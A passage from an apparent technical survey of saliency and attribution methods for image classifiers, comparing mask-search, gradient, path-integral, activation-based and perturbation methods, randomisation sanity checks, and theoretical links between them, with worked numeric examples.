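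Extremal Perturbations instead fixes the area, say at 10% of the image, and searches for the mask of that size that keeps the score highest. It enforces the area by sorting the mask values and penalising their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros followed by ones. For five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the right total but a penalty of 1.2, so the penalty also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The method builds the mask from soft discs with a minimum width, which makes it smooth and rules out fine patterns.

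Fong and colleagues repeat the search for each of six areas (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image) and report the smallest that reaches the score of the complete photograph. At 1,600 steps per area, this takes 9,600 steps, compared with 300 for the original method, but the resulting area has a direct meaning. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than showing all of it.

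The pointing game, a common check, counts how often the highest point of a map lies on the object. Extremal Perturbations beat Grad-CAM in one of four combinations of network and dataset, scoring 88.0% to Grad-CAM's 86.6% with VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs. In the closest comparison on the larger COCO set, it came second to Grad-CAM, with 56.5% to 57.3%. However, maps score well in this game when they agree with human annotators, so a faithful map of a classifier that uses the background would score poorly.

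### Constraints inside the network

Wagner and colleagues wanted masks with a separate value for every pixel and colour channel, so they could not rely on smoothness. Instead, they required each of the network's internal units to respond no more strongly to the altered image than it had to the original at the same place. When a unit exceeded this limit, they blocked the gradient passing through it but left the network's calculation of the score unchanged. This kept the gradient from steering the search towards evidence that the photograph did not contain.

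Their test of this filter is the most direct evidence on artefacts. They took 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and searched each one for evidence of a class that was not in the picture, approximated by the class with the lowest predicted probability. The search started from a blank image and could restore any amount of the photograph, with no penalty on area. Without the filter, the search produced an image that the network classified as the absent class in 100% of cases for AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet50. One such image, produced from a photograph of an agama lizard, was classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the filter, the rate was 0.2% for VGG16 and zero for the other three networks.

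An unrestricted search can thus find apparent evidence for almost anything, so a high score for the kept part does not by itself validate a mask. The filter stops the search from creating evidence for absent classes on these four networks, which are all convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier. It is harder to establish whether masks for the correct class are equally free of artefacts, because real and false evidence then support the same label.

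The fine masks also reveal a colour cue that region maps miss. Masks for school buses preserved yellow, while those for minivans kept mainly edges. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels of photographs that VGG16 had classified correctly. Averaged over two swaps, 83.3% of the 21 minivans kept their label, compared with only 8.3% of the 42 school buses.

Elliott and colleagues drop the mask and search over pixel values directly. Their objective pushes the score of the predicted class below that of its closest competitor, and penalises changes to both the pixels and the network's intermediate layers. The second penalty, a perceptual distance, discourages changes that exploit the amplification between layers. The map shows how much each pixel changed.

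With this penalty, the changes concentrate on objects. On 2,000 ImageNet images, Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the main part of each map and counted an error if it overlapped too little with the annotators' box. The penalty reduced the error rate on VGG19 from 46% to 43%. The gain is modest, and they had tuned the choice of layers on 1,000 images that appear to be half of the same set. The altered photographs still look unchanged to a person, so a user cannot check by eye what evidence the search removed.

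### Searching without gradients

All the searches described so far need derivatives of the score with respect to the input. Fong and Vedaldi call their method model-agnostic, and it works for any differentiable classifier, but not for an online service that returns only labels and probabilities. Perturbation-based methods are therefore not always black-box. LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs, while mask optimisation usually needs the network itself, and Wagner and colleagues' filter also needs access to its internal units.

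ReX divides an image into four parts and tests every combination of them with the rest masked. It then subdivides the parts in any combination that keeps the original label. By default, it repeats this from 20 random divisions, ranks the pixels by their contribution, and uncovers them in that order until the label returns. The uncovered pixels form a sufficient set. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, applied ReX to 15 networks and 1,000 ImageNet images. The sufficient sets covered on average about 5% of the image for one ConvNeXt model, 25% for Inception-ResNet, and between 10 and 16% for three standard vision transformers. In all 15 networks, the sets were larger for misclassified images.

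Kelly and colleagues note that nearly all of ReX's altered images are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training images. A small sufficient set may therefore show that a network relies on little of the image, or only that it still classifies well when most of the image is blank. They also note that one photograph can contain several sufficient sets, and their comparison uses the highest-ranked one.

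A sufficient set of pixels only has to keep the top label the same, which is a weak condition. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a washbasin that ResNet50 recognises with a confidence of 0.6 in the full photograph but 0.04 in the sufficient set. For a ladybird, adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to the sufficient set changed the label to a young newt. Fong and colleagues found that the score rises with mask area for 98.45% of images, but they compared the best masks of each size rather than making arbitrary additions to one mask.

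Kelly and Chockler therefore also define complete sets. The classifier gives the same label when shown only a complete set, and no longer gives it when that set is removed. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the same definitions to medical images. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) optimises gradient-based masks for models that answer questions about pictures. It reports 7.4 seconds per sample for one mask used in both games, compared with 19.1 seconds for two separate masks.

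### A path instead of a distribution

LIME's sampling distribution and weights can be specified before the classifier runs. In a mask search, the classifier's response to each image determines the next one, so two classifiers given the same photograph are tested on different images. The search's only specified distribution is the jitter, which shifts each mask by a few pixels.

The search path also depends on where it starts. Suppose the score in the four-region example varies smoothly with the visible fractions a, b and c of the three dogs, as 0.9 − 0.8 × (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). At the complete photograph, fading one dog slightly doesn't change the score because the other two are fully visible. The score's gradient is therefore zero, and any deletion increases the area penalty, so a deletion search that starts there stops at once. A search that starts from the fully deleted image restores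 the wall and leaves the dogs deleted, if the area penalty is small. Fong and Vedaldi start from the smallest central disc that removes 99% of the score, which avoids the area around the original where the score is flat.

More samples make a RISE map more precise because RISE estimates an average, but the mask search does not, so more steps do not add precision in the same way. A value near 0 in a deletion mask means that the pixel belongs to a group whose joint removal lowers the score. The pixel may have no effect on its own, so mask values are not effect sizes. Fong and colleagues argue that a single extremal mask still describes many images, since no smaller mask reaches the same score. That holds only among the smooth masks they allow, and only if gradient descent has found the best one, which is not guaranteed.

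However, the finished mask can be tested on images that were not used in the search. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further, cut them into hard-edged shapes and used them to replace parts of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, noise or blur. The search had used only blur, but the scores fell quickly with all three replacements, which would be unlikely if the masks were tuned to just one.

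## How do gradient and other internal methods differ?

Fong and Vedaldi's mask search uses derivatives of the class score to choose the next altered image. Gradient methods display these derivatives directly, without altering the image. One backward pass through the network gives a derivative for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, whereas covering the pixels one at a time would take 50,176 forward passes. Path methods repeat the backward calculation on several images, Grad-CAM stops it at a late layer, and relevance propagation uses different rules for it.

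### The plain gradient

The gradient map gives pixel value i the number

g_i = ∂f/∂x_i

which is the change in the score per unit change in that value, if everything else stays the same. Many maps show only its size and not its sign, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would raise the score or lower it.

The gradient can be close to zero at a pixel that determines the classification if the score has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. Garreau and Mardaoui plotted Inception V3's prediction as a photograph was blended step by step into its replacement image. One of their curves levels off where the network's confidence is very high.

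Gradients can be close to 0 when a classifier is confident, partly because of softmax. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. If the other logits stay fixed, this factor shrinks every pixel's value equally, so the map looks the same after rescaling. Surplus evidence is a bigger problem because it can reduce an important region's value to 0, which rescaling cannot fix. The toy classifier returns the smaller of 1 and 3 × x1, where x1 is the visible fraction of the region. Its slope is 3 until a third of the region is visible and 0 after that, so the region gets 0 in the complete photograph. Logits can level off in the same way, so explaining them instead of probabilities does not always help.

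Gradient maps also look speckled. Most convolutional networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The derivative jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Neighbouring pixels feed different combinations of units, so their derivatives can differ sharply even in a smooth patch of sky. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) notes that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise.

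SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients of N noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad_i = (1/N) × Σ_n g_i(x + noise_n)

SmoothGrad draws its noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Sarpong and Commey point out that as the number of noisy copies grows, the average gradient approaches the gradient of a smoothed classifier, which returns the mean score over noisy versions of its input. This is not true of a common variant that averages absolute values. SmoothGrad does little against saturation unless the noise is strong. In the example above, with σ = 0.2, only about 4 noisy copies in 10,000 fall below a third, so the average slope is 0.001 instead of 0.

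Gradient times input multiplies g_i by the pixel value x_i. The product estimates how much the score would fall if that value were changed to zero, assuming the slope stays constant along the way. For a linear classifier without a constant term, these estimates are exact and add up to the score. For other classifiers they can be badly wrong, because the slope may be very different further from the photograph.

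### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the single slope with an average over a whole series of images. It starts from a baseline image x', often plain black, and moves in a straight line to the photograph x:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, an even blend of the baseline and the photograph at α = 0.5, and the photograph at α = 1. At each small step, the change in score equals the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times its change in value. Adding up the steps gives the total change in score, so the map's values sum to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness.

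Averaging the gradient along the line corrects for saturation. In the smooth version of the four-region example, with the score 0.9 − 0.8 × (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), the plain gradient is zero at the full photograph. On the straight line from the empty image, the dogs' visible fractions a, b and c all equal α, and the derivative for each dog is 0.8 × (1 − α)². Integrating from α = 0 to 1 gives 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.267 for each dog and 0 for the wall. These add up to 0.8, the full difference in score between the two images.

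Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, each dog gets 0.247 and the total is 0.741. Completeness requires the values to add up to the difference in score, so if they do not, the software took too few steps. This check does not show whether the baseline or the path was a sensible choice.

The baseline matters because of the factor (x_i − x'_i). With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The black sheep that RISE highlighted for "cow" would be nearly blank in a map made this way.

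Integrated Gradients can look weak or respectable on the same network depending on its baseline, which is a default setting. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured this effect on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. They restored pixels in the map's order of importance, then removed them in the same order. They subtracted the average score during removal from the average score during restoration, so a higher result is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

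### Changing the path

The path affects the result even when its endpoints stay the same. In the example with three dogs, if the path reveals all of A first, then B, then C, the score rises by 0.8 while A appears and stays flat afterwards, so A gets 0.8 and the other two get 0. The values still sum to 0.8 because completeness holds for any smooth path between the two images. Completeness therefore doesn't determine how the total is divided among the pixels.

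Researchers have proposed many paths other than the straight line. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred photograph and sharpens it. Kim and colleagues' Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid stretches where the score is erratic. Its path therefore depends on the classifier, much as the path of a mask search does.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, depends only on the photograph and the baseline. They argue that the straight line introduces fine texture as fast as large shapes, and that faint texture on a nearly black image produces erratic gradients before the network can recognise anything. Their method treats each colour channel of the difference x − x' as a matrix and splits it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition. Each pattern has a singular value σ_i that measures its strength.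 The strong patterns mostly contain large shapes and the weak ones fine detail. Pattern i starts to appear at

s_i = (1 − ω) × (1 − σ_i/σ_1)

and is complete at s_i + ω, where σ_1 is the largest singular value and ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern thus appears between α = 0 and 0.4. One with a tenth of its strength appears between 0.54 and 0.94. At ω = 1 all patterns grow together and the path is the straight line again.

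With a black baseline, the new path more than doubled the score on the 500 photographs, from 0.156 to 0.345. With a blurred baseline, it scored 0.314, only slightly above the straight line's 0.304. Much of the gain on this network therefore seems to come from reducing the harm done by the black baseline. The score also depends on ω. On photographs of pets, again with ResNet18, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below the straight line's 0.379. The main experiments used three convolutional networks and no vision transformer. Kim and colleagues stress that their mathematical argument for the path does not prove that the resulting maps are faithful.

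### Activations and attention

Grad-CAM works from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. A feature map A^k is a coarse grid that records how strongly detector k responds in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average derivative and adds them up:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k × A^k )

Z is the number of cells in the grid, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. For ResNet50 and a 224 × 224 image, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM overlay come from enlarging this grid.

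The weight α_k measures how the class score would change if detector k responded slightly more strongly everywhere at once. That is a change inside the network, and there may be no photograph that would cause it. The averaging can also hide evidence. If a detector responds equally in two cells, and a stronger response would raise the score in one and lower it by the same amount in the other, the average is zero and both cells drop out of the map. Sarpong and Commey describe HiResCAM, which avoids this by multiplying each cell's response by its own derivative. They also list Score-CAM, a hybrid that uses each feature map as a soft mask on the photograph and records the resulting class score. It needs no derivatives, but on ResNet50 it takes 2,048 forward passes, one per feature map.

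Vision transformers have attention matrices, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch. Attention rollout averages each layer's matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the connections that bypass attention, and multiplies the results across layers. It doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map for "husky" and "wolf". Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same prediction. Relevance propagation for transformers sends one class's score back through the attention and other layers, so it produces a separate map for each class.

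### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the class score. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_i' z_i'j ) × R_j, with z_ij = x_i × w_ij

Here x_i is the output of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixels' values add up to the score. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 2 and −1.9, a unit with relevance 1 would pass on 20 and −19. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, and the γ-rule gives positive contributions more weight. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so the name LRP covers a family of maps.

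LRP does not correspond to any particular change in the image, except in special cases such as a ReLU network without constant terms, where the ε-rule gives the same map as gradient times input. DeepLIFT explains the change from a reference image to the photograph. It runs the network on both and traces how the differences in activations add up to the difference in score. For the unit that returns the smaller of 1 and its input, going from input 0 to input 3 raises the output by 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 1/3 where the gradient would use 0. The saturated region from the earlier example then gets its full credit of 1. Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT depends on the reference, but it does not run the network on any images in between.

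### Access and cost

| Method | Access | Resolution | Change it considers | Passes per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives | pixel | tiny change to one pixel value | 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | derivatives | pixel | pixel fades to zero at a constant slope | 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad | derivatives | pixel | tiny changes to noisy copies | 1 backward per copy |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives | pixel | baseline turns into the photograph | 20 to 200 backward |
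| Grad-CAM | one layer's activations and derivatives | 7 × 7 cells (ResNet50) | a detector responds more strongly everywhere | 1 backward |
| LRP | all weights and activations | pixel | none in general | 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | all weights and activations | pixel | reference replaced by the photograph | 1 backward |
| LIME | outputs | superpixel | random superpixels removed | 1,000 forward |
| RISE | outputs | shifted, blurred grid cells | random cells blacked out | 4,000 to 8,000 forward |

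Each gradient step requires a forward pass before the backward pass, so it can take more computation than a query. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 steps for Integrated Gradients and 1,000 queries for LIME. LIME therefore takes 50 times as much computation if a step is equivalent to one query, and about 17 times as much if a step is equivalent to three. The advantage of Integrated Gradients shrinks with more steps. Kim and colleagues used 200, which would be equivalent to 600 queries at three queries per step, compared with LIME's 1,000. Those 200 steps took about one second per image on a current NVIDIA B200 processor.

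LIME and RISE require more computation than gradient methods, but they need only the classifier's outputs. They also work on models without useful derivatives and on programs that pass a network's output through fixed rules. Garreau and Mardaoui give the example of a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients returns an empty map.

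Perturbation also measures an actual change in the score. If occlusion gives a region the value 0.4, the classifier's score fell by 0.4 when the grey square covered that region, and anyone with access to the classifier can repeat the measurement. The gradient only predicts such a change, and the prediction fails where the score has saturated. Perturbation's advantage is largest for single removals, because a LIME coefficient comes from a formula fitted to many measured scores, and the formula may fit them poorly.

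### Randomisation tests

A map that would look the same for an untrained network is of little use, even if it takes little computation and has fine resolution. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether maps depend on what a network has learned.

The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output to the first layer. For Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network classifies new images no better than chance, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test on small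 networks with two sets of greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. This method sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produces very similar images. People tend to mistake such outlines for an explanation because an object's edges usually coincide with what they expect the classifier to use.

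Randomizing the top layers of Inception v3 left the outline of a bird visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so only the digit shows up in the map, whatever the derivatives are.

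Even the passes depend on the similarity measure. Under SSIM, which compares small patches of two images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did. Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM's result as only a partial pass.

### Criticism of the tests

Binder and colleagues noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in the randomisation tests but clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover parts of the image. They traced the discrepancy to two flaws in the randomisation tests.

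One flaw is that noise scores well. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The speckle in gradient maps helps them in the same way, so a low similarity may reflect noise as much as dependence on the weights.

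The other flaw is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16's layers up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. LRP's maps still gave little relevance to a lake surface and to grass. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake, no layer above them can, trained or random, so a faithful map should stay blank there. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomising one layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their previous values. The network had changed only in part, so a completely different map would misrepresent it.

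These arguments weaken the case for using the tests to rank methods. They do not apply to a map that stays the same when all the weights are random, because the lower layers have then lost their learned weights too. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good explanation should depend on the weights. They also mention earlier objections, including findings that the same method can pass or fail depending on the network and the task.

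Researchers still use the tests, with changes. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses them as one of several diagnostics and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, after randomising the last three layers of VGG16. By Binder and colleagues' reasoning, we should expect some of that stability, because all the convolutional layers kept their weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every convolutional and linear layer and replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions. These changes only partly answer the criticism, because noise would still score well on both measures.

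*Playing the network backward* also includes perturbation methods, which the 2018 experiments left out. On the fully randomised ResNet-50, the output no longer depended on which superpixels were visible, so LIME and KernelSHAP correctly returned a constant map.

The result for RISE was less clear in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a vision transformer. After full randomisation, RISE's maps had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with the originals, although the ranking of the patches had changed. Integrated Gradients maps changed most, with a cosine of 0.628. The high value for RISE is probably due more to the measure than to the method, because two maps that share RISE's high background have a cosine close to 1. In the four-region example, RISE's values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 have a cosine of 0.999 with a flat map.

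## Are the two families measuring the same thing in different neighbourhoods?

A derivative measures the effect of a very small perturbation, so gradient and perturbation methods may be measuring the same thing at different distances from the photograph. Han and colleagues prove a version of this for eight methods, four from each family. In their account, each method fits a linear surrogate model g to the classifier f. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood that supplies the altered images and in the loss, which measures how far g is from f.

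The four perturbation methods are LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and C-LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define C-LIME as a variant of LIME for continuous data. It adds normally distributed noise to every input value instead of removing regions, gives all altered inputs the same weight and fits g by ordinary least squares.

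### One pixel, eight methods

Suppose an image has a single pixel with value 2, the perturbation replaces that value with 0, and the classifier's score is f(x) = min(x, 1). The score equals the pixel's value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that.

The gradient at 2 is 0, because the score is flat there. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.159, because 15.9% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, and the rest have slope 0. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, by the distance of 2 and gives 1. Occlusion gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. LIME and KernelSHAP have only one region to switch on or off, so they fit a line through the same two scores and also give 1.

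The table lists the neighbourhood and loss that Han and colleagues assign to each method, with its value in this example. They use zero as the replacement throughout.

| Method | Altered images | Loss | One-pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | original plus normal noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | gradient matching | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | original plus normal noise | gradient matching | 0.159 |
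| C-LIME | original plus normal noise | squared error | 0.159 |
| Gradient × input | original multiplied by a number just below 1 | gradient matching | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | original multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching | 1 |
| LIME | random features set to zero, more weight near the original | squared error | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, Shapley weights | squared error | 1 |
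| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | squared error | 1 |

Each value describes the classifier well for some inputs. The gradient's surrogate predicts a score of 1 for every pixel value, which is right between 1 and 2, but at 0 the true score is 0. LIME's surrogate is right at 0 and at 2, but at 1 it predicts 0.5 when the true score is 1.

The values also have different units. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return a change in score per unit of pixel value, while the other five return a change in score. SmoothGrad's 0.159 should therefore be compared with Integrated Gradients' average slope of 0.5.

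### Matching slopes or matching scores

Squared error is the familiar loss from regression. It compares the two models' outputs on each altered image:

squared error = mean of (f − g)²

Gradient matching compares their slopes instead:

gradient matching = mean of (slope of f − slope of g)²

A linear surrogate has the same slope w everywhere. Under gradient matching, the best w has the smallest mean squared distance from the classifier's gradient over the neighbourhood, so it equals the mean of that gradient. When the neighbourhood is formed by adding normal noise to the input, this mean is SmoothGrad by definition.

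Integrated Gradients scales all pixels by one shared random multiplier, but takes a separate derivative for each pixel's own multiplier. In the smooth version of the three-dog example, it gives each dog 0.267 because the visible fractions of the other two dogs, b and c, are always equal. If b and c varied independently between 0 and 1, the slope 0.8 × (1 − b)(1 − c) would average 0.8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.2, the value from LIME with equal weights.

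Gradient matching cannot recover the surrogate's constant term, since adding a constant to a function leaves its slopes unchanged. It also needs a neighbourhood in which pixels vary continuously. LIME's regions are either present or absent, so there are no slopes to compare and only squared error can be used.

The choice of loss can change the result even when the altered images are the same. If the single pixel has value 4 instead of 2, Integrated Gradients still returns 1, but a least-squares line through the scores of the same blends has a slope of only 0.625 per unit of the multiplier. The slope is lower because the whole rise in score now happens in the first quarter of the multiplier's range, and least squares gives little weight to changes near the ends.

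### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

With normally distributed noise, however, the two losses lead to the same explanation. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree in expectation, so their results converge as the number of noisy copies grows.

For one pixel with value x, let a be its noisy value, σ² the variance of the noise and p(a) the normal density around x. The density has an unusual property: its derivative is −p(a) × (a − x)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, which gives

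mean of f′(a) = mean of f(a) × (a − x)/σ² = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

The left side is SmoothGrad. The right side, a covariance divided by a variance, is the standard formula for the slope of a least-squares line, so it is C-LIME. This identity is Stein's lemma. Agarwal and colleagues use its multivariate version, which also allows the noise in different pixels to be correlated.

In the one-pixel example, SmoothGrad needs the classifier's slope at each noisy copy, while C-LIME needs only the score. Both give 0.159, so a user can estimate an average gradient from a classifier that returns only scores.

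The theorem's wording covers any function, but Stein's lemma does not hold for functions that jump. Suppose the score is 1 if the pixel is above 1 and 0 otherwise. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0. C-LIME returns 0.242 because the darker noisy copies score lower. The proof therefore works for ordinary neural networks but not for random forests.

C-LIME converges much more slowly than SmoothGrad. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of noisy copies needed grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of inputs. C-LIME needs more copies because it fits a surrogate by least squares, and the best fit is not unique when there are fewer copies than unknowns. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the surrogate has 150,529 unknowns.

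Their experiments were far smaller and did not include images. They trained networks with ten units per hidden layer on simulated data with two features, financial data from Polish companies with 15 features, and online shopping records with 11 features. About 100 noisy copies were enough for the two methods to give nearly the same explanation.

The proof also has little bearing on LIME as people use it on photographs, because image LIME removes whole superpixels and adds no noise. In the one-pixel example, C-LIME gives 0.159 and LIME gives 1.

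### LIME on a linear classifier

Garreau and Mardaoui found a different bridge between the families, and theirs does apply to image LIME. It starts from a linear classifier with a weight λ_u for each pixel x_u. Let r_u be the replacement value at pixel u, and let z_j be 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is not. Each pixel in superpixel j then has the value

r_u + z_j × (x_u − r_u)

Putting these values into the classifier gives

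score = Σ_u λ_u r_u + Σ_j z_j × [ sum over pixels u in j of λ_u × (x_u − r_u) ]

This formula is linear in the z_j, like the ones LIME fits. The surrogate can therefore match every score exactly, and the coefficient for superpixel j must be the bracketed sum of weight times (pixel minus replacement). The result does not depend on the kernel width, because the fit is exact whatever weights the kernel assigns. It assumes that LIME has enough altered images to determine the coefficients and that its penalty is negligible.

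If a superpixel has three pixels with values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and weights 1, 2 and 3, replacing it with black gives a coefficient of 0.2 + 0.8 + 2.7 = 3.7. LIME's default is to replace it with its average, 0.5, which gives −0.3 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 0.7. If all three weights were 2, the default would give exactly 0, because deviations from an average cancel out. LIME would therefore not detect the superpixel's effect on a classifier that responds only to the superpixel's overall brightness.

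If the classifier is linear and all the methods use the same regions and replacement, then occlusion, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients (summed over the region) give a region the same score as LIME. They disagree on real networks because those networks are not linear between the photograph and its replacement.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients on deep networks

Garreau and Mardaoui therefore approximated each network by a linear function whose weights are its average gradients along the straight line between the photograph and the replacement image. Applying the formula to this approximation gives the sum of Integrated Gradients over each superpixel. If the approximation is good, these sums should resemble LIME's coefficients.

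They tested this in 2021 on 1,000 images from the 2017 ImageNet competition and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. For each image, they listed the five superpixels with the largest positive values under each method and computed the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of five that share three superpixels score 3/7, or 0.43.

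| Network | Images | Layers | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Five superpixels chosen at random from 60 would score about 0.05 against a fixed list of five, so even InceptionV3's 0.35 is well above chance. But at 0.35, the two methods typically share only two or three of their top five superpixels, so a user looking at the highlighted regions would often get a different account from each.

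Depth seems to affect the overlap more than the number of parameters does. The 12-layer network has lower overlap than the four-layer one, though it has 550,000 parameters to the other's million. The near-perfect agreement at the top of the table comes from a network that classifies only 35% of images correctly. The figures do not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the two image sets differ in more than the networks trained on them and LIME's random sampling may account for part of the mismatch. None of the seven networks is a vision transformer.

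### What the scheme leaves out

Han and colleagues list several popular methods that do not fit a linear model to f under any neighbourhood and loss they allow: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, FullGrad, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backpropagation and the older deconvolution method. The rules of DeepLIFT and relevance propagation depend on how the network is built, so these methods can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, which no approximation of the function alone could do.

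Their reason for excluding Grad-CAM is less convincing. They group it with methods whose maps are independent of the model, based on earlier work on the derivatives of logits. But the same objection applies to a plain gradient computed from a logit, which they include. A simpler reason to exclude Grad-CAM is that its weights describe a change inside the network rather than a change to the image.

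Maps that show only the size of the gradient also do not fit the scheme. A surrogate built from absolute values has no negative weights, so it cannot reproduce a classifier in which some pixels lower the score.

LIME fits less neatly than the table suggests. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same inputs, and note that LIME as originally proposed breaks this rule. For a photograph, f takes 150,528 pixel values while g takes perhaps 50 ones and zeros. Treating the classifier as a function of the ones and zeros fixes the mismatch, but defining that function requires choosing the regions and the replacement. Occlusion also needs an adjustment because its surrogate is fitted to the drop in score, not the score itself.

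### No free lunch

Han and colleagues call their central result a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation g predicts the classifier well everywhere in one neighbourhood, the theorem guarantees that there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of the same type could achieve over all possible inputs.

The proof uses a new neighbourhood that consists of all images on the straight line from the photograph to the input on which g makes its largest error. This neighbourhood contains g's largest error, which is at least d because even the best surrogate has a worst-case error of d.

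In the one-pixel example, let the pixel range from 0 to 2. The best straight line is 0.25 + 0.5x, which is off by at most 0.25, so d = 0.25. The gradient's surrogate has no error between 1 and 2, but from 2 down to 0 its error reaches 1, well above the guaranteed minimum.

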